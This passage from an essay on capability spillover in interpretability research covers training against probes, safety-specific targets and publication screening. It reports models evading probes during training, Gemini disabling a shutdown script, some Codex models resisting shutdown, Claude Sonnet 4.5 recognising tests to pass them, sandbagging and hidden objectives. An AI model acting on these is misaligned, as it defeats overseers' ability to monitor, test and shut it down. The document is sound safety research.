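McGrath accepts that naive versions fail. His reply is that the details decide the matter, and the frozen copy is the most important detail. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping &amp; Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a later Goodfire paper, explain the mathematics. In simplified form, let p(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, and s(y) the probe's score for the unwanted property in that answer. Training tries to reduce the average score, Σ p(y)s(y). By the product rule,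 the effect of a small change in the model's parameters is

Σ s(y)·Δp(y) + Σ p(y)·Δs(y).

The first sum is the effect of making high-scoring answers less likely, which is what the developer wants. The second is the effect of giving the same answers a lower score, which is how a model evades a probe. If the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, the score of a given answer can't change and the second sum is zero. The model can then evade the probe only by writing text that wrongly gets a low score. McGrath reported that this did not happen. When his team trained for too long, the model became incoherent before the probe stopped working. The reward probes also picked good corrections equally well from the trained model's activations and the original's.

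His reply also includes a principle he calls "not fighting backprop". Backpropagation is the procedure that works out how each parameter should change during training. If the training data reward a habit, deleting the matching direction from each update fails, because the model learns the habit another way. An intervention is more likely to keep working when the model can learn an acceptable alternative more easily than it can learn to evade the intervention. Hallucination is a favourable case because nothing in the training rewarded Gemma for keeping its false claims, whereas training that gives an agent full marks for cheating creates much stronger pressure to evade the intervention.

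Later experiments support part of this reply and complicate the rest. In the interview, McGrath called it an extremely bad idea to let the training signal flow through the probe into the model being trained. Libon and colleagues, who don't work at Goodfire, did this with models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. When they kept the probe fixed during training, the model's activations shifted to where the probe classified them as safe, but the model still complied with harmful requests. When they updated the probe after each training step, compliance fell substantially. One model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas when asked for a tutorial on making a bomb. A freshly trained probe could still detect harmfulness about as well as in the original model, which counts against the fear that repeated updating would make a property undetectable.

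Fel and colleagues tried the same task and got better results with rewards read from a frozen copy. The trained model was less harmful at a given level of general performance and easier to monitor. They also tested the harder case of models that cheat on their tasks. Letting the signal flow through the probe suppressed the cheating but badly damaged the original detector, though fitting a new linear probe restored detection. Across their experiments, with models of up to 32 billion parameters, new linear probes worked in most settings. In some cases the information survived only in a nonlinear form that linear probes can't read.

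Fitting a new probe requires new labels, which limits how far the results extend. For hallucinations, Gemini can provide labels by looking up the facts. Nobody has an equivalent source of labels for a model that conceals its aims. A damaged detector would matter most in that case, and a researcher might not learn that it had failed. McGrath and Balsam seem to accept this point. They said in the interview that nobody should yet use these methods on a frontier training run, and Balsam advised against using them to make a model less deceptive. Balsam added that Goodfire sells monitoring tools and would lose part of its business if it destroyed the ability to monitor.

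For the longer term, McGrath suggests using less resource-intensive techniques during training and reserving different, more intensive ones for the final check. He concedes that this works only to the extent that the techniques differ. The most successful techniques rest on similar assumptions about how networks represent information, so a model that learned to evade one might evade several.

### Damage to oversight and capability spillover

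A model that has learned to evade a detector is harder to inspect, but not necessarily more capable. In 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan treated weaker oversight and greater capability as separate harms. They mentioned the danger that developers might train against published tests for deception, but thought it much less important than the effect on capability. In the dispute over Goodfire, critics have worried mainly about the damage to oversight.

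Damage to oversight reduces ΔS in the formula for a project's net value, ΔS − λΔC, so even someone who sets λ at zero, and therefore doesn't mind capability spillover, has reason to object to that damage. Spillover and damage to oversight can also occur separately. Using a probe to stop a model from writing needlessly long code improves its capability and probably does little to hide deception. Rewarding a model for not triggering a deception probe may make the probe useless without adding any capability.

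A precaution that keeps a detector reliable can increase capability spillover. Computing rewards from a frozen copy of the model protects the detector, but it also makes training on probes more reliable for any purpose, including commercial ones. Holding back a few detectors for the final check preserves oversight but doesn't stop anyone from using the published ones to improve a product. Diagnostic tools are still a better choice than general insights for limiting spillover, because a single detector helps developers less than a new theory of how networks learn. The size of that difference depends on the property the detector measures, since a developer will train on it only if changing that property is worth the effort.

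## Choosing safety-specific targets

Under the third selection rule, researchers choose properties that matter for safety but that few customers would notice, whatever method they use.

### Targeted and exploratory work

An early argument for this rule came up in a 2023 forum discussion of H3, an architecture whose designers drew on Anthropic's account of induction heads. One commenter reasoned that people can use an advance in interpretability either to improve models or to align them with human aims. Because improving models is easier and far more people work on it, the commenter argued, people will mostly use even an advance equally useful for both to improve models.

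The commenter compared two projects. Anthropic had tried to understand transformers and their training in general, and its work inspired H3 and a successor called Hyena. A group working on shard theory, a view of how training forms a model's values, had tried to understand values and little else. It produced activation addition, a form of steering that needs only a pair of contrasting prompts. The commenter thought the results differed because a broad search picks up whatever is easiest to find, and most of that concerns capability. The commenter recommended studying models' values or other features directly relevant to alignment. Such work could still be ambitious or theoretical, as long as it could only be useful for alignment and the researchers could roughly predict how it would be used.

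A second commenter doubted that the ease of improving capabilities settles the matter. Capabilities may be easy to improve because many approaches work, in which case one more adds little. If hardly anything works for alignment, a single workable approach could help a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that capability researchers need one success and have 20 independent ideas, each with a 20% chance of working. They will almost certainly succeed, and another such idea raises their chances by only about 0.2 percentage points. If alignment researchers have one idea with a 5% chance of working, a second like it raises their chances by nearly 5 points.

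That calculation assumes that researchers achieve each goal only once, but capability gains often add up. A method that halves the cost of training is still useful after another method has already halved it. So the reply shows a gap in the argument from ease but doesn't refute the conclusion, and its author didn't claim to refute it.

The second commenter also expected targeted projects to solve their chosen problems faster and more cheaply, but thought broad projects were more likely to help with problems nobody had known to target. This is a drawback of the rule, because researchers can only target dangers that someone has already described.

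The comparison between the two projects is weak evidence. Another group developed a very similar steering technique at about the same time, and a participant in the discussion recalled that it was inspired by research on a network trained to play the board game Othello. That research was exploratory, but it still led to an alignment method. The shard theory group's choice of target also didn't determine how other people would use steering, which was later used in training small models to write code.

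### Values and plans

*The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research* gives a narrower version of this advice. Its central claim is that working out a model's values is much safer than working out its plans, because developers can use what they learn about its plans to improve its planning.

A later project shows how that can happen. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, describes how Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a model trained to reason step by step with the base model it came from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders an earlier step. The base model could also backtrack fairly well once "Wait" had been written for it, and Venhoff and Arcuschin suspected that it mostly lacked the ability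 to identify when to backtrack. They had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model to determine when to steer it into backtracking. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. It still needed the reasoning model to run, so it didn't improve on the best system available, but Venhoff and Arcuschin had used a finding about how one model plans to make another better at solving problems.

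The other half of the advice is harder to follow, because researchers may have to read a model's plans to learn its values. The DeepMind team faced this problem when it investigated why models sometimes resist being shut down. In its experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved a series of maths problems in a computer terminal. Gemini was warned that asking for the next problem would lead to a shutdown before the series was finished, but it could disable the shutdown script. It sometimes did so, even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown.

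A model could disable the shutdown script to keep itself running, or because it gave finishing the problems priority over obeying the request. The action is the same in both cases, so the team read Gemini's written reasoning, a record of its planning. The reasoning suggested that Gemini was confused by two conflicting instructions and sometimes put the maths first. When the team then stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied.

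Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt. The DeepMind team couldn't examine those models, but speculated that training for coding may make a model seek out anything that resembles a coding puzzle, including a script it could disable. If so, the tendency is hard to classify as either a value or a capability. It resembles a value because the model pursues puzzles nobody asked it to solve, but it may also contribute to the model's coding ability, so someone who explained it would learn about both.

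The distinction therefore works better for judging results than for choosing projects. The team had to read Gemini's plans to learn that it had disabled a script to finish its maths. That finding doesn't give anyone a better planner, whereas learning when a model should backtrack does. The same difficulty affects John Wentworth's idea of redirecting a network's search towards what people want, because researchers would have to find the search before they could read its target. The commenter who recommended studying values was wary of work that locates search processes, and wanted its results to go only to alignment teams at the leading laboratories and a trusted group outside them.

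### Which targets add least to general performance

Safety targets differ in how much solving them would improve an ordinary product. Six common targets, ordered from least to most improvement, are awareness of being tested, hidden objectives, refusal, deception, sycophancy and hallucination. This order is a judgement about likely uses, and the middle places are debatable.

**Awareness of being tested.** Stopping a model from noticing that it is in a test gives its developer more reliable test results without benefiting users. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and on one about talking to a real user,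 then subtracted that difference while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Google DeepMind notes that the subtracted direction might itself contain something that induces bad behaviour, but doubts that this explains the result.

Even safety-specific targets carry some risk of spillover. A participant in the H3 discussion feared that studying how models recognise their situation would help someone build models that do it better. Another replied that a developer with that aim could probably learn more, and more easily, by testing models' behaviour.

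**Hidden objectives.** Finding a model's hidden goal lets a developer remove it or delay release, but doesn't give the model a new skill. Marks and colleagues trained a hidden goal into a model and asked other researchers who didn't know the goal to find it. The DeepMind team considers this a good test of whether people can understand a model, but notes that the researchers had a dataset containing some of the suspicious training documents, so some of their solutions amounted to a sophisticated text search. The same methods might fail on a goal that no document describes.

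Sandbagging, when a model deliberately performs worse than it can, is a closely related target, but work on it affects performance much more directly. In a companion piece on research areas, Google DeepMind suggests using a model's internals to detect or prevent sandbagging, partly because a sandbagging model would be less useful for safety research. Stopping a model from sandbagging improves its performance because its developer can then use abilities the model already had.

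**Refusal.** Making a model refuse more reliably doesn't improve its other answers. Armstrong and colleagues' transfer of refusal directions between models is the most extensive recent result. But developers have a commercial interest in reducing refusals of harmless requests, and interpretability can help find those refusals. Jiang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to analyse the answers of several frontier models and found that Grok-4 was unusually cautious. A company could use such a finding to make its product more helpful or less careful.

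**Deception.** The commercial value of catching deception depends on what the model lies about. Few customers would notice a model that misleads its developers about its long-term aims, but an agent that falsely claims to have run software tests wastes its users' time. DeepMind proposes using this second kind of lie as a naturally occurring test for deception detectors. So the easiest cases to find are also ones developers already have reason to fix.

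The companion piece calls a deception probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues a nice proof of concept, but warns of serious conceptual problems with naive approaches. A detector might respond only when a model's reasoning explicitly includes "I should lie now". That detector would do very well on a benchmark full of such cases but miss strategic deception completely.

**Sycophancy.** A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear. Correcting this should make it better at reviewing code or pointing out flaws in a plan, so the work overlaps considerably with improving general performance. There may be less commercial pressure to correct it, because some users enjoy being agreed with. A project led by Christina Lu first asked what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, and found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent it. The team then aimed to use this direction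 to reduce sycophancy and resist attempts to bypass safeguards, without a loss of capabilities. That standard penalizes capability losses but not gains.

**Hallucination.** Customers pay for correct answers, so reducing hallucinations improves almost any product. Goodfire's use of probes as rewards to reduce hallucinations is the clearest recent example. Earlier, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando used sparse autoencoders and came across features that seemed to indicate whether a model could recall facts about a person or thing. Steering with these features could make the model invent an answer when it would otherwise have declined, or reply "I don't know" to a simple question. Obeso and colleagues later built a dedicated dataset and used it to train state-of-the-art hallucination probes.

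The targets with the least commercial value also tend to be the hardest to check. Researchers can check for a hallucination by looking up the claim, but they have no similar reference for a model's hidden goals. Choosing these targets to reduce spillover may therefore leave researchers with weaker evidence that a method works.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose several of these targets by asking what would be most useful. It had previously aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely. In December 2025 it announced a shift to "pragmatic interpretability", which means working directly on problems that people need to solve for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work) to go well.

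The team had been disappointed by progress towards its old goal. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed a model's activations with errors that showed no sign of disappearing. Networks often compensate when a researcher disables one of their components, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Most existing techniques don't work well on the long chains of sampled text and calls to outside tools that reasoning models add. Meanwhile, newer models had begun to show behaviour that researchers could previously only speculate about, such as awareness of being tested.

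Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had been moving in this direction for some time. In July 2025 he told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that he now saw interpretability as one useful tool among many for safety. He described the change as going from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

The team's experience with sparse autoencoders in 2024 strongly influenced its new approach. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda recalled that the team spent the first half of that year improving scores for how well the method reconstructed a model's activations, and learned little about whether it was useful. The team then tried the method on practical tasks. It was good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of, but simple probes and steering vectors did better when researchers already knew which concept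 they wanted to detect or change.

Each project now needs a "North Star", a goal that would help AGI go well, and a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. If the goal is to stop future models from acting differently when tested, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. The team tries simple methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning. Researchers can still run exploratory projects, but after a fixed period, ideally two weeks, they look for a task that would show whether they have found anything real.

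Nanda described three filters for choosing projects. The problem has to matter for AGI going well, interpretability researchers have to be well placed to work on it, and empirical testing has to be possible on current models. Capability spillover isn't among the filters, and the team's main post doesn't discuss it.

The team left spillover out of its criteria and looked for safety value. It settled on deception, hidden goals and models' awareness of being tested, which the rule would also favour. If the team is right about what is useful, researchers can often follow the rule without giving up safety value. But this is one team's judgement of its own field, and few others have its access to frontier models and their training data.

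The team's advice also overlaps only partly with the advice for limiting spillover. The team strongly recommends research on how reasoning models work, an area in which Venhoff and Arcuschin improved a base model's performance. Another of its proxy tasks is to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appears in every training example, without changing the data. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang did this by removing unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training, and used the method to prevent emergent misalignment. Misleading cues also harm ordinary performance, so a developer with no interest in safety could want the same method. Finally, the team holds work on toy models and very small language models to a higher standard because the results may not generalise. This conflicts with the advice to study such models to limit spillover.

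A more general problem for the rule is that, in the team's view, most safety-relevant contributions from interpretability are methods. Today's models are so unlike future ones that a fact about one of them is rarely useful in itself, but it can show that a technique works. If that is right, the main product of a project on deception may be a better way of building probes. A safety-specific target limits what a project learns about models much more than it limits how its methods can be used.

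### Metrics and understanding

Some critics think the pragmatic approach sacrifices understanding. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post, Yogesh distinguishes two ways to judge a project: whether it taught researchers something real about how a model works, and whether it improved a chosen measure, such as the detection of deception. Yogesh expects the second standard to displace the first. Interpretability methods require extra work on a model's internals, but they have to compete with methods that take less effort because they skip that work. Researchers then continue with whichever methods score best, even if another method would have taught people more.

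Yogesh's example is a recent technique in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Its developers acknowledge that the descriptions can include things the activations don't contain, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to which part of a description. Yogesh concludes that the technique doesn't provide real understanding and may not be a safe monitor either, and advises researchers to commit to either understanding or monitoring.

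The DeepMind team had anticipated part of this objection. A proxy task can test understanding, as the search for a hidden goal does, or it can be a prediction that follows from an explanation and might turn out to be false. This is a good answer to the charge that metrics and understanding are opposed, but a less convincing one to the worry about which lines of research will continue, since a slow project may have no testable prediction after two weeks. The team accepts that it could miss breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much exploratory work to do. It wants part of the field to continue such work but thinks too many researchers already prefer it.

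Others defended open-ended research more strongly. A commenter on the team's post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. When asked about the post at a workshop, David Bau replied with the history of glassmaking in Venice, which *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares to the change now under way in interpretability. Even the work on Sonnet 4.5, the DeepMind team's leading example, partly supports open-ended research, since it began when Lindsey's team wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking that it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful for confirming a result but not much help in reaching it.

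Concern about spillover complicates the case for curiosity. Another commenter on the DeepMind post suggested that curiosity had driven most AI progress until commercial incentives took over, and hesitated to encourage more of it even among safety researchers. If a focus on metrics leads to fewer general insights about how networks compute, capability researchers will also have fewer to borrow. The higher a researcher sets λ, the more this offsets some of the loss Yogesh describes. With λ near zero, the researcher has to decide without that offset whether better results on today's safety problems are worth knowing less about how models work.

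## Screening projects and results for spillover

A project that uses an old open model, builds only a detector and targets deception can still produce something that capability researchers want. Screening means checking each project for capability uses before researchers start the work or release the results. They can fill in a questionnaire about their own work, measure how a method affects a model's general abilities, or ask someone else to read the work first.

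### The X-Risk Sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika designed a questionnaire, the X-Risk Sheet, to help safety researchers analyse how a paper affects existential risk, meaning a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's potential. Six of its 15 questions deal with the balance between safety and capability:

- Question 9: How does the work improve safety more than general capability? A simple way to answer is to argue that it improves safety and has no appreciable spillover.
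- Question 10: What is one way in which the work hastens general capabilities or existential risk? This is there to make researchers argue against themselves.
- Question 11: Does the work advance tasks that capability researchers already work on?
- Question 12: Does it improve, or facilitate research towards, any of a long list of goals that includes efficiency, reasoning, planning and text generation?
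- Question 13: In humans, does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict the skill? If so, improving it in a model may amount to making the model more intelligent.
- Question 14: Does the safety gain come along with a capability gain, or as a result of one?

Researchers answer the first two questions in writing and tick a box for each of the others that applies. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that no single answer is decisive.

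A method with no capability benefit may go unused, and an earlier question on the sheet covers this risk. Researchers have to say whether their approach trades off strongly against capability or economic usefulness, because developers under competitive pressure may not adopt one that does. Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately misleading inputs, makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary images and much more expensive to train. Hendrycks and Mazeika count this as evidence of low spillover, but they also tick the box for competitive pressure.

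They include five completed sheets as examples, two of them for papers they helped to write. In three of the five they name a link to capability and then explain why they left question 12 unticked:

- Other researchers had used adversarial training to improve language models. This wasn't part of the paper under review, and it looked like a one-off gain.
- For Jiminy Cricket, a set of text adventure games that test whether agents behave morally, the team had modified a widely used software library so that GPT-2 generated text faster. The sheet acknowledges this as a contribution to capabilities research, but a minor one, since other tools already gave similar speedups.
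- Better anomaly detection might improve active learning, in which a model's uncertainty determines which examples it learns from next. There had been little crossover so far.

These are sensible reasons to think that the spillover was small. But question 12 is about whether the work facilitates research towards efficiency, among other things, and faster text generation plainly does. By leaving the box empty, Hendrycks and Mazeika answered a factual question with a judgement about the size of their own paper's spillover. Anyone who looked only at the boxes would miss the GPT-2 speedup, so the written answer to question 10 is more useful.

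The excuse for the speedup also needs scrutiny, because researchers can apply it too broadly. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, disputes the argument that pushing capabilities hardly matters if others are likely to do the same soon. The Jiminy Cricket team had a better case because comparable tools already existed, so nobody had to predict what others would do.

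### What self-assessment catches

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) includes the completed questionnaire for a set of interpretability methods. These methods find the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept such as honesty, then use it to monitor or steer the model. Both designers of the questionnaire co-authored the paper, so it's reasonable to expect careful answers.

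On question 9 they wrote that the work mainly improves transparency and control. The underlying model stays fixed and the method only nudges its behaviour, so general capabilities don't improve broadly. On question 10 they named one danger, which was that people might worry less about deceptive AI, and developers or countries might then race harder.

That concern is real, but it doesn't involve anyone using the methods to build a better model. The paper's introduction reports a gain of 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Zou and colleagues attribute the gain to greater honesty, but a customer would see a model that gets more answers right. Researchers have since used steering, the family of techniques that includes these methods, to train small models to reason better. The answer to question 10 doesn't mention such a use.

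Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, were much more forthcoming. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of a system's attempts and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. People differ in what they can judge reliably. Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated four judges, each with a speciality, and showed that sending every comparison to the best-qualified judge raised the average final reward from 396 to 756 on a pole-balancing task and from 259 to 890 on a walking task.

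In their answers, they noted that reward models had already improved language generation, and that further progress might produce more capable systems, hasten existential risk, and let people with less expertise train advanced systems for harmful purposes. They acknowledged that their project could help make agents more helpful and better at research and sequential decisions. They published their work, and although they weren't sure, they still expected better reward modelling to reduce existential risk overall.

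Daniels-Koch and Freedman's experiments used simulated judges and two simple control tasks, and their best-judge rule needs information about expertise that nobody has for real people. The methods in *Representation Engineering* work on large language models, so their paper did not necessarily have more spillover than that one. Daniels-Koch and Freedman could also spot the danger more easily, because by 2022 human feedback had clearly made language models more useful, while steering had no comparable record in 2023.

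Researchers assessing their own work are good at catching capability uses that already have a track record and side effects they can see, such as a faster sampler, but poor at catching uses that other people have yet to invent. Self-assessment also depends on effort. The answer to question 10 in *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) tells readers little, since it says only that the work speeds up AI as any comprehensive model of society might, by helping people think about integrating technology.

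Still, asking directly about capability spillover is better than not asking, since a general statement of societal impacts can omit it. The statement in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) covers malicious manipulation, misplaced confidence in safety tools, unequal resources, leaks of private data and distraction from broader governance, but not capability spillover.

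Researchers usually complete the sheet for a finished paper, long after choosing the project. They could also answer questions 9 to 14 from a research plan. They would know less at that stage, but they could still act on the answers with little effort.

### The claim that measurement can separate safety from capability

A forum post titled *Request* urged people to stop directly pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. It didn't ask them to avoid every project that might advance capabilities, because a lot of alignment research is potentially entangled with capabilities research. One commenter objected to talk of entanglement, arguing that the two may be hard to separate by conceptual analysis but can be separated by measurement. Researchers can record a safety score and some general capability scores, apply the method, and see which scores change. The same commenter claimed that transparency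 research had produced almost no spillover. Another commenter offered Hyena, the successor to H3, as a counterexample.

This is the test that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, and it works for a finished method such as Goodfire's training against hallucination.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used measurement for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether common safety benchmarks measure anything apart from general capability. If they don't, a company can train a bigger model, watch its safety scores rise and advertise the result as safety progress, which is what the title refers to. Their method has four steps:

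1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark so that the models' scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. This single combination accounted for 70.8% of all the variation.
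3. Each model's capability score is its position along that combination. If B is the table of rescaled scores, with a row for each model, and v is the list of weights, then model i scores (B · v)ᵢ. Llama-3 70B Instruct got 4.58 and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat got −7.56.
4. They tested the same models on a safety benchmark, arranged so that higher always means safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores. This compares rank orders. It is 100% if the most capable model is also the safest and so on down the list, and −100% if the order is exactly reversed.

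They treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
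| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting human-written attempts to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

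Scores on around half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The results were similar for training compute, so developers can raise many of these scores by using more compute for training.

Two measures of nearly the same property can give opposite results. A model is well calibrated if it's right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU, while another, root mean square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1%. Ren and colleagues explain the gap by splitting the Brier score in two. If a is how often the model is right when it claims confidence c, then, in simplified form, the score is the average of

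(a − c)² + a(1 − a),

and lower is better. Only the first term measures calibration. Take a model that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time, and another that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first scores 0.09 and the second 0.24, simply because the first knows more.

Ren and colleagues conclude that intuitive arguments are a poor way to predict how safety benchmarks correlate with capability, and that it is hard to tell in advance which benchmarks will be independent of it. This casts doubt on picking safety-specific targets by reasoning about who would want them. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability. They also prefer measures that exclude capability by design, because people tend to stop following conventions about how to use a benchmark. For example, the bias benchmark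 BBQ includes an easier version meant only for comparison, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result.

In 2025, some of the same researchers followed their own advice with MASK, a benchmark that scores a model's honesty separately from the accuracy of its beliefs. They found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Researchers who train models against probes, such as Prasad and colleagues, have also begun to report general performance alongside their safety results.

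### What measurement leaves out

None of this measures the spillover from interpretability as a field. Ren and colleagues left out transparency because it had no well-established benchmarks. Better benchmarks would help with part of the problem, but a project's spillover has two components:

ΔC = ΔC(tested model) + ΔC(models that others build).

Running benchmarks before and after applying a result estimates only its effect on the model at hand, since nobody has built the other models it might influence yet. An idea often has no effect on the model at hand. For example, explaining how a transformer copies text doesn't change any transformer, so the explanation would pass any before-and-after test even if it later inspired many model designers.

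A correlation across models concerns how capability affects safety scores, so it doesn't show how a safety project affects capability. For example, more capable models were more sycophantic. That is a good reason to work on sycophancy, since developers can't expect scale to solve it, but a project that made a model more candid could still improve the product.

TruthfulQA scores have an 81.2% correlation with capability, but a model can also score higher for other reasons. The correlation therefore doesn't prove that Zou and colleagues increased a model's capability when they raised its score by steering it. Finding out would require running a wide range of capability benchmarks on the same model with and without steering.

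The correlations are most useful for choosing which problems need safety researchers. Ren and colleagues argue that if a safety property improves as models get more capable, researchers should usually leave it and work on a problem that will persist. That advice doesn't help them judge whether the replacement project will help capability researchers.

### Asking someone else

In 2023, Hobbhahn and Chan advised researchers who were unsure about publishing to ask someone more senior. They thought newcomers didn't need to worry about their first unsupervised project because it was very unlikely to do much harm. Neel Nanda agreed, and suggested that anyone reading a draft ask whether the result would directly help a capabilities researcher in a way that adds nothing to our understanding of models. He thought tracing indirect effects was too difficult to be worth the effort.

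A senior safety researcher may not know the answer to Nanda's question. Someone who trains frontier models knows which problems are holding training back and what laboratories have tried without publishing. This is especially useful for judging whether a finding would give a laboratory a head start, because a finding that every large laboratory already has can't speed any of them up. But this person is also the best placed to use the idea. A promise of confidentiality may stop her from repeating it, but she will still know it when she decides what to try next.

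The leak matters less if the interpretability researcher would have published anyway, since the capabilities researcher would then have read the paper. It matters a great deal if the finding would otherwise have stayed private, or if it reveals a promising idea that nobody has started work on. A capabilities researcher is therefore a better choice for checking a finished draft than a secret plan.

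When harmful findings are rare, even a fairly good reader can do as much damage as good by screening them, and mistaken warnings may do more of that damage than leaks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has 100 findings, each worth 20 units of safety if published, and that publishing any of five of them would do 100 units of harm. A reader flags three of the harmful findings and ten harmless ones, and the group withholds all 13. It avoids 300 units of harm and gives up 260 units of safety, for a net gain of 40. If each withheld harmful finding has a one in ten chance of leaking, the expected gain falls to 10, and one more false alarm turns it into a loss of 10.

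Under a policy that Conjecture published in 2022, staff classify information as public, private or secret, and only named individuals have access to secret projects. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally doesn't publish capabilities research, because it doesn't want to accelerate progress. That policy sorts work by purpose, so it doesn't settle whether to publish an interpretability result that has capability uses. Neither company appears to have published figures on how many safety findings it has withheld or how often its reviewers were right. No public track record exists for judging whether expert readers can spot spillover.

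### The bird flu papers

Biology has a better-documented case. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each produced a version of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. The US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review both papers before publication. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended leaving out details that would let others repeat the experiments. At the end of March 2012 it reviewed revised manuscripts and supported full publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within three months.

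The board may have been right to change its mind. The revised manuscripts were clearer about the danger, including that ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air had not died of it. The board also heard more about how the findings could help monitor wild strains, and nobody had a workable system for giving the withheld details only to the scientists who needed them.

The board members were specialists with complete manuscripts, an identifiable danger and several months to consider it. They still reversed their unanimous advice, and on one paper they ended up divided two to one. Someone reading an interpretability draft over a weekend has to predict what strangers will do with an idea, which is harder than judging a recipe for a virus. The board also became involved after the viruses existed, when only their description could still be controlled.

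### What to do with a flagged project

In the 2023 debate, Stephen Casper argued that researchers should often avoid work that is too risky to publish, because even unpublished work can be misused or copied and they can usually find something more clearly beneficial to do. He allowed for exceptions, such as helping a more cautious developer stay competitive, but wanted risky work left to people who had given up any financial stake in the results.

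Casper's advice is good for a project that hasn't begun, provided a comparable alternative exists, because dropping the project then wastes little more than the time spent planning it. The advice is weaker when no other project addresses the same problem. Nanda considered superposition one of the biggest open problems in the field and thought work on it was well worth the spillover. The advice also doesn't help once a team has an unexpected result, because the team members already know it and can only choose whom to tell.

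Hobbhahn and Chan proposed publishing such results in stages, starting with a few trusted people and organisations. They argued that most of a project's direct benefit for alignment comes from a fairly small community working on similar topics, and that a wider audience mainly brings recruits to the field and citations that academics need.

If they're right, sharing findings only with trusted colleagues preserves much of the safety value that withholding them would lose. In the invented example, suppose those colleagues can get half the safety value from the 13 flagged findings, but the wider circulation raises the leak rate to three in ten. The group then avoids 210 units of harm and loses 130 units of safety value, for a net gain of 80, compared with 10 when it told nobody.

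It isn't clear how anyone would organise this in practice. Nate Soares favoured research closure across a whole community, but that community doesn't exist. One participant in the debate could recommend little more than keeping work inside a single research group, and admitted having no better answer for independent researchers. They also suggested a website where authors would choose their readers, who would agree not to use the work for capabilities without permission, but couldn't picture it working. Work with a limited release can also spread further than planned. Nanda's grokking work began as a forum post and spread widely among academics after he described it on Twitter.

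Publishing is reasonable when developers can already get the flagged material elsewhere, or when the safety benefit clearly outweighs the head start. Sometimes researchers can also remove the flagged part. The Jiminy Cricket team could have released its games without the code that made GPT-2 faster, and safety researchers would have lost only some convenience. Researchers usually can't do this with a general insight about how networks compute, because safety and capability researchers want the same explanation.

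## The objection that useful work always spills over

Choosing or screening projects helps only if some useful projects have less spillover than others of equal value, and if somebody can recognise them in advance. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, doubted both conditions in the 2023 debate over publishing. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on understanding a network, aligning it or improving it without also making progress on the other two.

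### One technology tree

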